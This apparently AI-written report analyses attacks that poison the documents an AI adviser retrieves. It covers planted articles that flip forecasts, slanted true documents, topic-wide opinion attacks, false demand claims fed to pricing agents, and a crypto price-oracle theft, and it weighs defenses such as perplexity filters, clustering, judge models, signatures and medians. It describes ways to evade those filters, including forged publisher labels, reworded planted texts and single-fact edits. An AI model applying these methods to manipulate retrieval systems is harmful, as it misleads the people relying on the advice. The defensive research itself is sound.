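Suppose a company is considering a new market, and a proposed rule will decide whether the venture pays. If the company enters and the rule passes, it gains 10 million. If the rule fails, it loses 4 million. With p for the probability that the rule passes:

expected value = 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

Entering breaks even when p is 4/14, or about 0.286. An AI adviser that puts p at 0.15 gets an expected value of −1.9 million and recommends staying out. If an attacker plants articles that raise the estimate by 0.22, the average shift for one of Lu and Zhang's forecasters, p becomes 0.37, entering appears to be worth 1.18 million, and the adviser recommends it. The true expected value is still −1.9 million, but the rule has a 15% chance of passing, in which case the bad advice will appear to have been good.

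A shift of 0.22 reverses the advice only if the starting probability is between about 0.066 and 0.286. The same attack can therefore change the advice given to one client but not another. This may partly explain why the success rate of Wang and Saxena's attacks on trading agents ranged from 34% to 87% depending on the stock.

An attacker can also change the facts, such as the size of the gain. The table gives the expected value of entering, in millions, when planted documents change the probability, the gain or both.

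| Probability that the rule passes | Gain of 10 million | Gain of 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −1.90 | −1.15 |
| 0.22 | −0.92 | +0.18 |

Neither error reverses the advice alone, but together they do. Correcting either error would restore the right recommendation, but a reviewer who tested each one separately in an otherwise clean model would conclude that neither mattered.

The effect of false evidence also depends on the company's other options. Suppose the company could wait for the vote and then enter for a smaller gain of 8 million, with nothing to lose if the rule fails. Waiting is worth 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 million, more than either entering now or staying out. At the false probability of 0.37, waiting is worth 2.96 million and entering now only 1.18 million. To get the company to enter now, the attacker would also have to make waiting look impossible, perhaps with a false report that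 a rival is about to sign up every distributor.

Finally, slanted evidence can change the weights the adviser gives to gains and losses. A cautious board might count each million lost as two, which changes the formula to 18p − 8. Entering then scores −1.34 at a probability of 0.37, so the false forecast no longer reverses the advice. But a planted article claiming that companies in this industry suffer more from hesitation than from losses could persuade the adviser to drop the extra caution. A fact-checker would have trouble calling that claim false because it is an opinion.

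### True documents that argue one side

*Factual Yet One-Sided* measures how much an attacker can achieve without stating anything false. The study used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, in areas such as public policy and the ethics of technology. For each topic, the researchers added two to seven documents that all argued for the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and concluded that every one contained verifiable, sourced claims and took a clear side.

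Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions, and another model scored each answer +1 if supportive, 0 if neutral or −1 if opposing. The average score is therefore the share of supportive answers minus the share of opposing ones.

| Planted share of the documents on a topic | Score, planted documents in favor | Score, planted documents against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
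| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With no documents planted, the score was +0.043. At the highest level, when the planted documents were in favor, supportive answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points.

Planted documents made up a larger share of what the model read than the percentages in the first column suggest. At 18.9%, documents arguing in favor filled an average of 1.7 of the five places in the context, or 35%, and documents arguing against filled 1.4. Four models from other companies also shifted toward the attacker's position, although Google's Gemma barely shifted when the documents argued against.

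### Balancing the evidence

The study's remedy is to control the mix of documents that reaches the model, without having to identify which ones an attacker planted. A small classifier labels the top 20 retrieved documents as for, against or neutral. The system then picks the two best-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document, searching down to rank 50 if the top 20 don't contain enough. It also instructs the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides.

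These are the scores at the highest level of poisoning:

| Planted documents | No defense | Instruction only | Balanced documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement comes from balancing, presumably because an instruction can't supply arguments that are missing from the context. Choosing documents that differ in content works less well, since five documents can make five different arguments for the same side. When the planted documents argued against, this method let fewer of them through than balancing did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), yet the answers were more slanted (−0.148 compared with +0.038).

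Labeling 20 documents for the defense took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer. When no documents had been planted, an automatic judge rated answers written with the defense higher for covering the arguments (4.5 out of 5, versus 4.0 without it) and about the same for accuracy.

Equal quotas make sense for questions with no accepted answer, the only kind in the study, but they could do harm when the honest evidence is lopsided. In the market-entry example, most good sources would indicate that the rule will probably fail. If the model received two documents on each side and gave each outcome a 50% chance, it would value entering at 3 million, a worse error than the planted articles caused. The method also needs two sides to balance, so it wouldn't work for a choice between six suppliers.

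### Turning opinions on a whole topic

Earlier attacks on opinions worked mainly by changing which documents the system retrieves. In *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker gets a chatbot to reveal the passages it retrieved and uses them to train an imitation of its retriever. The attacker then searches for a short string of words that raises a document's rank in the imitation, and adds that string to documents that already argue for the desired view. Those documents tend to rise in the real system too.

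The attack moved between 30% and 57% of answers on 30 contested topics toward the attacker's side, depending on the retriever and the model. A move from opposition to neutrality counted as a success. When the researchers asked the same questions twice with nothing altered, 7% to 10% of answers changed. With 30 topics, each answer is worth more than three percentage points, and the paper gives two results, 53% and 63%, for what appears to be the same test.

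Defenses against false facts work less well against slanted opinions. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then builds a final answer from the keywords that recur. Chen and colleagues report that it limits the success rate of attacks on factual questions to about 5% or less, but that FlippedRAG, an attack on opinions, still succeeded 40% to 47% of the time. A slanted passage is harder to filter out than a single wrong answer because it contains many loaded words and phrases that can recur often enough to be kept.

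*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targeted all the questions a user might ask about a topic, such as whether binge-watching is good for you. It used a language model to add missing subtopics to existing documents, then inserted a short string to make those documents rank higher. On a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favor), the attacked answers differed from the originals by about 0.5 on average. But answers differed by 0.24 even with nothing planted, so the attack accounts for only about half of the difference.

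*DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later attack from many of the same researchers, targets related questions instead of the main one. To spread the view that AI stocks are in a bubble, an attacker would plant material that comes up for questions about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment or the dot-com crash. An investor who asks several of these questions might take the answers as independent support for the same conclusion.

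The researchers tested 40 topics with an average of 146 related questions each, and planted ten documents per topic. They moved 27% to 33% of answers with one retriever and 12% to 14% with a stronger one. Some of those changes probably happened by chance, because with the stronger retriever, PoisonedRAG's documents reached the model on only about 1% of questions, yet 4% to 6% of answers moved in the intended direction.

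### One sentence about weak demand

Companies also use AI systems to set prices, where the effect of bad evidence is easier to measure because profits can be calculated. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated markets in which two or three competing firms each used a language model to price a product that costs $1 to make. The simulation ran for 300 rounds, and the models received recent prices and their own firm's profits.

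The attacker altered what one firm's model read. Some attacks changed only the presentation, for example by writing a rival's price as 147 cents instead of 1.47 or listing the firms in a different order. Others added a sentence of market commentary, such as a claim that demand was weakening, although demand in the simulation never changed.

The researchers scored each market with an index that is 0 when firms earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn cartel profits. The table shows the results for two firms when the sentence about weak demand is included, with and without two defenses.

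| Model | Nothing altered | Sentence added | Sentence removed by a filter | Limits on the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | +0.36 | −1.89 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | +0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | +0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | +0.59 | −1.09 |

The study's demand formula can be used to convert these scores into prices. A score of about −1.95 means no profit, so the two GPT models ended up selling at roughly cost. Gemma's −3.84 is the score two firms would get if both charged about 57 cents for a product that costs $1 to make. Even a firm that believed the sentence would have had no reason to charge so little, because under the formula the most profitable response to a rival's price is always more than 25 cents above cost, however weak demand is.

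The gloomy sentence itself caused most of the drop in scores. When Lee and Park put neutral sentences in the same place, three small models scored 1.1 to 4.3 points higher than they did with the gloomy one. Larger models were not reliably safer. Of four versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the second-smallest was affected most, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama still lost 1.88 points.

The evidence that presentation alone matters is much weaker. Changing the number format raised Llama-8B's score by 1.28 on average, and changing the order raised it by 0.99. But the same model scored −1.19 with nothing altered in the main experiment and +0.79 in the control runs, and that difference is larger than either effect. Some of the format changes also rounded the prices or revealed extra digits, so they changed the information as well as its presentation.

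The two defenses have opposite weaknesses. The filter deletes any line labeled "Market signal", so it fully blocks an attack that uses that label, but it would also delete true news about demand that carries it. The price limits forbid selling below cost or changing the price by more than 15% in a round. A price equal to cost satisfies both rules, and most of the defended models ended up near that price. Claude Haiku did worse with the limits than without them.

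A competitor that used this attack would also reduce its own profits, because the untargeted firm's price moved by 83% to 99% as much as the target's. Customers would gain, at least until one of the firms gave up. An attacker who wanted to buy the product cheaply, or who had bet against both companies' shares, would have a clearer motive.

### What readers believed afterwards

Whether poisoned advice does damage also depends on how much people trust it. Chen and colleagues had 54 people use a question-answering system, which drew on clean documents for half of them and poisoned documents for the other half. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they supported three causes.

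| Topic | Attacker's aim | Average rating, clean system | Average rating, poisoned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | More support | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | Less support | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Medical aid in dying | Less support | 4.70 | 2.66 |

The gaps average 1.2 points, or 20% of the scale's range. All three were statistically significant, but the comparison relies on ratings from after the session, so some of the difference could come from who happened to be in each group. In an experiment with 54 students, *Topic-FlipRAG* found shifts of more than 16%.

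The *DiscourseFlip* experiment is better designed because it measured opinions before and after. It randomly assigned 81 students to three groups and used two topics, Joe Biden and LeBron James. In the group that asked a poisoned system four rounds of questions on each topic, 52% moved toward the attacker's side, and the average shift was about 23% of the scale. Opinions in the group with a clean system stayed largely stable.

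Gong and colleagues asked the third group to look for manipulation in the poisoned answers. Only 22% correctly identified Biden as the target, and 7% identified James. On the Biden questions, another 52% sensed manipulation but blamed the wrong person or issue, so about three quarters suspected something. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the attack is largely imperceptible. It's unclear how much of the suspicion the poisoning caused, because nobody did the same task with a clean system.

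These three experiments measured opinions, and none had participants choose a supplier, an investment or a policy. Wang and Saxena's trading agents did make investment decisions, but no person decided whether to follow the advice. The effect of poisoned advice on a manager's decision therefore has to be inferred from other tasks, and it could be smaller or larger than the shifts in the students' opinions. It could be smaller because a manager with money at stake has more reason to check the advice, and may have colleagues who disagree with it. It could be larger because a manager may know nothing about an unfamiliar supplier except what the system reports, whereas most people already have an opinion of Joe Biden.

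## What can be detected by examining the content?

A manager who knows nothing about a supplier can't tell which documents about it are false, so it would help if software removed the false ones before the AI adviser read them. Many proposed defenses attempt this using only the text and, sometimes, what a model learned in training. They don't check who published the text or whether other sources report the same thing.

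A check's usefulness depends on both its catch rate (the share of planted texts it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of genuine texts it flags). A filter that stops nearly every attack in a test can still be useless if it also discards half of the genuine news articles.

### Text that is too predictable

The filters that failed against planted web comments rely on perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to each of the N words before reading it:

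perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A text in which every word had a probability of 1/9 has a perplexity of 9. Filters that remove high-perplexity texts also did badly in other tests. *TriShieldRAG* cites a test by Zou and colleagues in which such a filter ranked planted texts as more suspicious than genuine ones 25% of the time on Natural Questions and 12% on MS-MARCO, when guessing would give 50%. In the thirteen-attack benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, a perplexity filter changed the attacks' success rates on Natural Questions by at most four percentage points, and the largest changes were increases.

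A filter that is right 12% of the time can still be useful, because reversing its verdicts would make it right 88% of the time. Lu and Zhang used this kind of reversal to detect their fake news articles, flagging text that was too predictable. The fakes had a median perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. With the threshold set to flag 5% of genuine articles, the filter caught every fake. It caught 92% when a different model scored the text.

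Then they had the writing model vary its word choice more. The median perplexity of the fakes rose to 5.8, and the share the filter caught fell to 31%. The articles that got through still flipped 67% of eligible forecasts, compared with 75% without the filter.

Other studies find that planted and clean texts overlap. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, report that many planted texts have perplexities in the normal range for clean ones. Zhang and Stadie tried Binoculars, a more sophisticated detector of machine-written text. It placed about a third of their fabricated stock articles outside the normal range for genuine news, but only 4 of 230 articles written for prediction-market questions. A different model wrote most of the second set, working from real passages on the subject, which may explain the difference.

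Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show whether the text is false, because honest companies use AI to draft press releases and people can write false ones themselves.

### Groups of similar passages

An attacker who asks a model for five texts supporting the same false answer usually gets five similar texts. TrustRAG looks for this similarity by sorting the embeddings of the retrieved texts into two clusters and removing a cluster whose embeddings are unusually close together. It also compares the wording within each cluster, to avoid removing genuine texts whose embeddings are close to that of a planted one. In a second stage, the model generates its own account of the relevant facts without using the retrieved texts, compares this with the remaining texts and discards those that conflict with it.

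These are attack success rates for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with a small Llama model answering:

| Planted texts | No defense | Clustering only | Clustering and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering works well against several planted texts but poorly against one, because a single text has nothing to cluster with. This is a serious gap, since CorruptRAG and AuthChain need only one. The results for five planted texts also overstate how well the filter works. After clustering, the model answered 67% of those questions correctly, close to the 70% it answered correctly with no documents at all. The filter had presumably left so few documents that the model was relying on what it learned in training.

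An attacker can also make the planted texts less alike. When Zhou and colleagues varied the texts' style and reasoning, attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time, but both stages of the defense were running, so the model's memory may have blocked most of the attacks. *GuardRAG* (2026), a newer clustering defense, scored 99% on its own detection measure against varied texts, but 72% against an attacker who knew how the filter worked and spread the texts out to evade it.

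*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) combines clustering with a check for words that recur across passages, on the theory that texts written to promote the same answer must share some key terms. This defense was more effective. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones ten to one and were divided into several distinct groups, the attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 99% without the defense.

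Genuine texts also form tight groups. When dozens of newspapers reprint a wire story almost word for word, a filter that deletes near-identical passages would delete the most widely covered news first. This may be why TrustRAG wrongly flagged almost every genuine text in the benchmark once the collection contained many correct texts.

### Several filters in a row

Running several filters should catch more poisoned passages if each filter misses different ones. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three. The first converts the retrieved passages into embeddings with a second model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second removes passages whose opening words closely match the question, as PoisonedRAG's do. The third has a language model answer the question from memory, then drops any passage that strongly contradicts that answer. By default, the third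 runs only when the first two disagree.

With 50 passages retrieved per question, TRIS cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Nearly all of the benefit on Natural Questions came from the second filter, which cut the success rate to 4% by itself. The first filter alone cut it only to 33%, and the third alone had no effect.

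The second filter is also the easiest to avoid. When the researchers reworded the question at the start of each planted text, the retriever still found almost all of the texts, but the filter caught almost none. With the first two filters running, this version of the attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions items and 44% of HotpotQA items. Turning on the third filter cut the Natural Questions rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

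In the test with reworded questions, the first filter removed roughly half of the planted passages but also about a third of the genuine ones. It removed about 17 of the 50 passages per question, and only about 2.5 of those were planted.

TRIS also failed when the system retrieved only five passages, with attacks succeeding 85% to 93% of the time. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of clustering so few texts. Another likely cause is that the system goes back to the unfiltered passages if the filters remove everything. If all five passages are planted and the filters correctly remove them, the system uses them anyway.

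Adding filters can weaken the defence. Running all three on every question raised the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 3% to 9%, because the third sometimes removed genuine passages. Munir and colleagues also withdrew any claim that TRIS resists adaptive attackers better than TrustRAG after giving TrustRAG a fairer set-up.

*TriShieldRAG* shows how layers of defense can fail together. Its system screens documents when they enter the collection, ranks retrieved documents by apparent trustworthiness, and compares answers from three companies' models. It cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on the Natural Questions dataset from 79% to 1%. But when the planted documents had a different format, all 500 that the researchers tested passed the first screen. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defense.

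The three models couldn't make up for the failed screen because they all read the same passages. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale up to 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time. The researchers had expected the later layers to work as long as planted texts made up less than half of what the models read, but on one collection the measured limit was 21%.

### Words that drive the answer

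Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look at how passages affect the model instead of how they read. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each word pushes the model toward beginning its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". With y for that phrase and xᵢ for the embedding of word i:

influence of word i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, taken with respect to xᵢ

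A large value means a small change to the word would greatly change the probability of the phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential words in each passage, ignoring common words and words from the question, and looks for any that recur in at least four of the five retrieved passages. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring word as the target, and raises an alarm if the same influential words appear in at least three passages.

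At these settings, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned sets of passages and 13% of clean ones. It also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer about 81% of the time, which would help an investigator work out the attacker's goal. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

TRACE detects agreement between sources, but sources often agree because they are right. Chen and colleagues collected 17 sets in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of tests on these sets, usually flagging the correct answer as suspicious. They acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish a true consensus from a false one, and that it isn't suited to catching a single planted document.

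A single document might stand out in other ways. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a filter based on attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its context. Attacks designed to beat the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time, still less often than attacks on an undefended system, and the attacker had to tune each passage separately.

### Asking a model whether a passage is fabricated

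The most direct check is to ask a model whether a passage is fabricated. Zhang and Stadie did this with four models, showing them each retrieved passage by itself, along with the date of the forecast.

| Model | Fabricated articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
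| All four | 98% | 46% |

When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, these models identified it 94% of the time. They can often pick out the most suspicious passage, but they have no reliable threshold for rejecting one, and in a real system the number of fakes isn't known in advance.

The forecasting models removed 99.7% of invented articles when used as a filter on stock questions. The share of opposing forecasts that reversed fell from 74% to 23%, which is about the rate expected by chance when the forecaster never reads the article. But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages in the context and 47% of genuine new articles added as a control. Zhang and Stadie explain that a model can't verify an event that happened after its training, so real and invented news look alike to it.

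That is a serious drawback for a forecaster. With nothing planted, turning on the filter changed 27% of decisions, while rerunning the system without it changed 18%. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% stayed that large and kept the same direction. Direction accuracy didn't measurably fall, but these forecasts had been right only about half the time to begin with, so there was little accuracy to lose.

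The filter did much worse against articles that were mostly true. The researchers took 46 genuine articles and changed one fact in each to favor the attacker. The filter removed 35% of them, almost exactly the rate for genuine passages, so it essentially could not detect the change. These articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without the filter.

Still, 32% is much less than the 74% that invented articles achieved without a filter. A judge model therefore limits the attacker to smaller lies, which it can't catch. Operators can combine it with partitioned retrieval, which limits how many of a system's answers one article can affect.

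### Ten planted passages among 10,000

Suppose a company scans an archive of 10,000 passages, 10 of which are planted. A filter with a 5% false-positive rate flags about 500 of the 9,990 genuine passages. Even if it catches all 10 planted ones, only 10 of its about 510 flags (2%) are correct. If it catches 31% of them, as Lu and Zhang's filter did once the writing varied, about 3 of its about 503 flags (0.6%) are correct.

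With c for the catch rate, f for the false-positive rate and b for the share of items that are planted:

share of flags that are correct = cb ÷ (cb + f(1 − b))

The table applies this formula to the measured rates, assuming one item in 1,000 is planted. For TRACE, an item is the set of passages retrieved for one question.

| Check | Caught | False positives | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, ordinary machine writing | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
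| Perplexity, varied machine writing | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |
| TRACE, five planted texts | 88% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Judge model, invented article | 99.7% | 34% | 0.3% |
| Judge model, one fact changed | 35% | 34% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the share of flagged items that were planted equals the share of planted items in the archive, so a reviewer would do as well by picking passages at random.

Chen and colleagues raise the same problem and recommend TRACE only as a first screen before a closer check. At TRACE's measured detection and false-alarm rates, most of its alarms would be correct only if attackers targeted about one question in eight or more.

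The arithmetic is less discouraging when a filter looks only at passages retrieved for a question that someone has a reason to attack. If one of five passages is planted, a judge model that catches 98% of fakes and flags 46% of genuine passages will be right in about 35% of its flags:

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 4 × 0.46) ≈ 0.35

False alarms matter less when software drops a flagged passage automatically and another passage contains the same information. They matter most with breaking news, when there may be only one genuine report.

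### The same words, true or false

One of Zhang and Stadie's fabricated articles reported a surprise $2.5 billion fine for Disney. A regulator could have imposed such a fine, and an honest reporter could have described it in the same words. A check based only on those words must give the same result whether the fine is real or invented, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

This is the basic argument that no check on content alone can separate a plausible false report from a true one of the same form. It can be put more precisely. Let D be the statistical distance between planted and genuine texts, which is 0 if the attacker produces exactly the same mix of texts as honest writers and 1 if the two never overlap. For any check on the text alone:

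catch rate − false-positive rate ≤ D

A large gap between the two rates therefore means that the planted texts differed detectably from genuine ones. The gap for Lu and Zhang's perplexity filter was 95 points on ordinary machine writing and 26 on varied writing. For the judge model, it was about 65 points on invented articles and 1 on articles with a changed fact.

The argument is sound, but it applies fully only when D is zero. Many attackers won't get that close, so checking content can still help. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the models picked out invented articles 94% of the time, so those articles must have differed from genuine news. But attackers can shrink D because they choose how to write, and changing one fact in a real article seems to be an easy way to do it. The researchers hadn't even tuned the altered articles against the filter.

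Detection is a different problem when the checker has more than the article to work with. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark on altered financial news, gives models two tasks. In one, the model reads a single paragraph, without an original to compare it with, and has to say whether it is true. In the other, it sees the original and altered versions side by side and has to identify the kind of alteration.

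### Mistakes that give a false report away

Some false reports can't be true because they contradict themselves. Lu and Zhang's small writing model sometimes got its dates wrong, for example by giving a team's record for a season that hadn't started. Numbers can also be inconsistent. Suppose a genuine article says that revenue rose 15%, from $4.0 billion to $4.6 billion. If an attacker changes only the last figure, to $3.4 billion, the article still claims a 15% rise, but its figures show a fall. A program could catch that without any other information about the company.

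Careful attackers can run the same program before they publish. Zhang and Stadie, for instance, kept an altered article only if it still read as competent news. The chance of detection also depends on how much the article repeats itself, since a short report that a company has lost one contract may contain nothing to compare.

Range checks on numerical feeds can automatically reject impossible values, such as a negative share price or a poll in which 130% of people answered, but they won't catch a false price that is close to the real one.

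Checking content against known facts catches more. Lu and Zhang's fake article about Tether's bankruptcy put the company's reserves at $10 billion, when it had more than $100 billion of its currency in circulation. A model that had learned the company's rough size could have rejected the story. Zhang and Stadie later found that three of their approved articles named former officeholders as current ones. An author had read every article against a checklist before approving it, so human reviewers miss these errors too.

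A model's memory is most useful for checking settled facts. In the TrustRAG experiments, adding the memory stage cut the success rate of a single planted text from 50% to 9% on Natural Questions. The drop was smaller on HotpotQA, from 47% to 18%, where the same model could answer only 38% of questions unaided. Memory doesn't help with recent events. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after their model's training, the third filter in TRIS returned no judgment on the passages for any of them. This was the right behavior because it removed no genuine passages, but it left only the other two filters to detect planted ones.

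False claims about facts that change are even harder to detect, because a true report of a new chief executive contradicts the model's memory just as a false one does. TRIS therefore keeps a contradictory passage if it contains evidence of a legitimate update. CorruptRAG's planted text is designed to look like such evidence, but Munir and colleagues tested only versions of PoisonedRAG.

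## What can be detected by checking the source and comparing sources?

A false report with the same wording as a true one usually still differs from it in where it came from and whether other sources agree. Software can check these two things without judging the text, but neither check directly establishes that a report is true.

### What a signature proves

A hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, changes completely if someone alters a single digit, so an operator who saves a document's hash can later check whether anyone has edited the document. This works only if the attacker can't also replace the saved hash.

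A digital signature adds the sender's identity. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the data, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. A valid signature means that someone holding the secret key signed exactly this data. An encrypted connection, like the one between a browser and a bank, confirms which server is replying and stops anyone along the route from changing the reply unnoticed. A version log records which account changed an item and when.

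None of these tools tests whether the data is true. For example, an agent could receive a share price of $212.40 from a supplier that signs its messages, even though the share trades at $221.40.

| How the wrong price arose | Does checking the signature catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the message on its way to the agent | Yes |
| An impostor without the supplier's key sent the message | Yes |
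| An intruder changed the supplier's database before the supplier signed | No |
| The supplier made a mistake or lied | No |
| Someone resent a genuine message from last week | Only if the signature covers the time and the agent checks it |

False news has come from authentic sources. The 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's real account. Zhang and Stadie cite a 2015 case in which someone filed a false takeover offer for Avon on EDGAR, the US securities regulator's filing system, and Avon's shares rose 20%. Checking the origin of either report would have given an agent more reason to believe it.

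Signatures are still worth using because they stop attackers who can't steal a key or get false data into the supplier's system. Investigators can also use them to decide whose system to examine first.

### An allow-list and forged publisher names

An allow-list admits material only from approved sources. Lu and Zhang tested one on their news forecaster by keeping only articles from the 2,000 most frequent of the about 10,600 publishers in their archive. They then planted five articles per question that favored the answer "yes".

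| Defense | Publisher named on the planted articles | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mixed | 74% |
| Allow-list | Obscure websites | 14% |
| Allow-list | Approved publishers, forged | 77% |

With the allow-list of publishers in place, articles planted on obscure websites flipped no more forecasts than the roughly 12% that flip by chance. The allow-list also left the forecaster's accuracy unchanged when nothing was planted. But it relied on a publisher label attached to each article, and forging that label restored the attack's full effect.

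The researchers wrote the false labels into their own copy of the archive, so the test doesn't show how hard forgery would be in practice. The difficulty depends on where the label comes from. If a crawler records the domain it downloaded a page from, an attacker would generally have to hack an approved site to get past the list. If a news service copies the name from the article itself, the attacker can just type in an approved name. Lu and Zhang therefore call for signed feeds or verified domains.

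Their list also ranked publishers by how much they publish, which is a poor guide to reliability. Even a carefully chosen list can let in false stories because, as Zhang and Stadie point out, it would probably include the press-release wires, which anyone can pay to use.

### Checking one numerical feed

Some simpler checks work on numbers. A range check can reject impossible values and sudden jumps. A rule against changes of more than 20% between readings would have blocked the false prices in *TradeTrap*, where Microsoft and Apple appeared to fall by about 60%.

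The same rule would reject genuine prices in a crash, so it is safer for the agent to stop and ask for confirmation than to keep using the old price. A patient attacker can also stay under the limit. If each false reading is 1% higher than the last, the price is 22% too high after 20 readings, and no single step looks unusual.

A staleness check compares a reading's timestamp with the current time. It catches a feed that stopped updating on Friday but still returns Friday's price on Monday, which a range check would miss because the price is plausible. It won't catch a supplier that puts a new timestamp on an old or invented price.

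### Five feeds and one false price

Comparing feeds can catch a wrong value that looks reasonable by itself. Suppose five feeds report the price of the same share as 100.1, 100.2, 99.9, 100.0 and 40. The mean is:

(100.1 + 100.2 + 99.9 + 100.0 + 40) ÷ 5 = 88.04

The median, the middle value in sorted order, is 100.0. One false feed has lowered the mean by 12% but left the median where it should be. Changing the 40 to 4 would lower the mean further, to 80.84, without affecting the median.

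If a system takes the median of five price feeds, and two falsely report 40 while the three honest prices are higher, the median is the lowest honest price, which is close enough for most purposes. If a third feed also falsely reports 40, the median is 40. For an odd number n of feeds, the median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as at most (n − 1)/2 feeds are false.

The feeds counted in that rule must be independent, but vendors often resell each other's data. Suppose each original source has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With five separate sources, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.12%. If three of the five vendors resell one exchange's prices, an attacker who compromises that exchange controls the median, so the risk is 5%, over 40 times higher. Counting the three resellers as one source and taking the median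 of the resulting three readings lowers the risk to about 0.7%.

Few trading agents seem to compare sources. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs and found none that both checked where a report came from and looked for agreement from another source before acting.

### A median that failed

UwU Lend, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost about $20 million on 10 June 2024 even though it used the median of 11 prices to value sUSDe, a token worth slightly more than a dollar. According to SharkTeam, a security company, ten of the 11 prices came from only five trading pools on the Curve exchange, two from each. The last came from another exchange, Uniswap.

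The attacker took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and used the money to make large trades in the Curve pools, which moved the prices the service was reading. Rekt's *Uwulend* explains that the attacker could borrow sUSDe at a price of 0.99 and then liquidate loans (force their repayment out of the collateral) at 1.03. The theft took three transactions and six minutes, according to CryptoSlate's *Hacker drains $19.5 million from UwU Lend in price oracle exploit*.

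Accounts differ on how many of the median's inputs the attacker controlled. QuillAudits, another security company, counts five manipulated sources out of 11, as does the analysis quoted in The Defiant's *Ethereum-based Lending Protocol Uwulend Suffers $20 Million Exploit*. SharkTeam's breakdown suggests that those five pools supplied ten readings. If all ten moved, the attacker controlled a large majority of the inputs.

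But one of the two readings from each pool is a moving average, which responds slowly to sudden trades. If only the other five readings moved, the attacker controlled a minority of the 11, and the median stayed within the range of the remaining six. That could still have been enough, because pushing five readings up or down can move the median to the highest or lowest of the other six, and a gap of 4% made this theft profitable. A median therefore protects well against a price of 40, but less well against a small error if the honest readings are spread out.

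A better defense would have been to count each pool once and add prices from exchanges where the attacker couldn't move the price with the same trades. A signature check wouldn't have helped, because the pools accurately reported their own prices, and a limit on large jumps wouldn't have caught a change of 4%.

### Separate answers from separate passages

A system can't take the median of several text passages, but it can limit the influence of any one passage by processing them separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which puts each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, into a separate model call. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer. RobustRAG combines the answers afterwards.

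The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine passages, six lead to the answer Everest, two to K2 and one to no answer. Everest leads by four votes, so one planted vote can't change the result. If the genuine votes were four to three, a planted vote for K2 could force a tie. The result is certain only when:

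lead among the genuine answers > number of planted passages

Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but it would count "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold and asks the model to answer from those alone.

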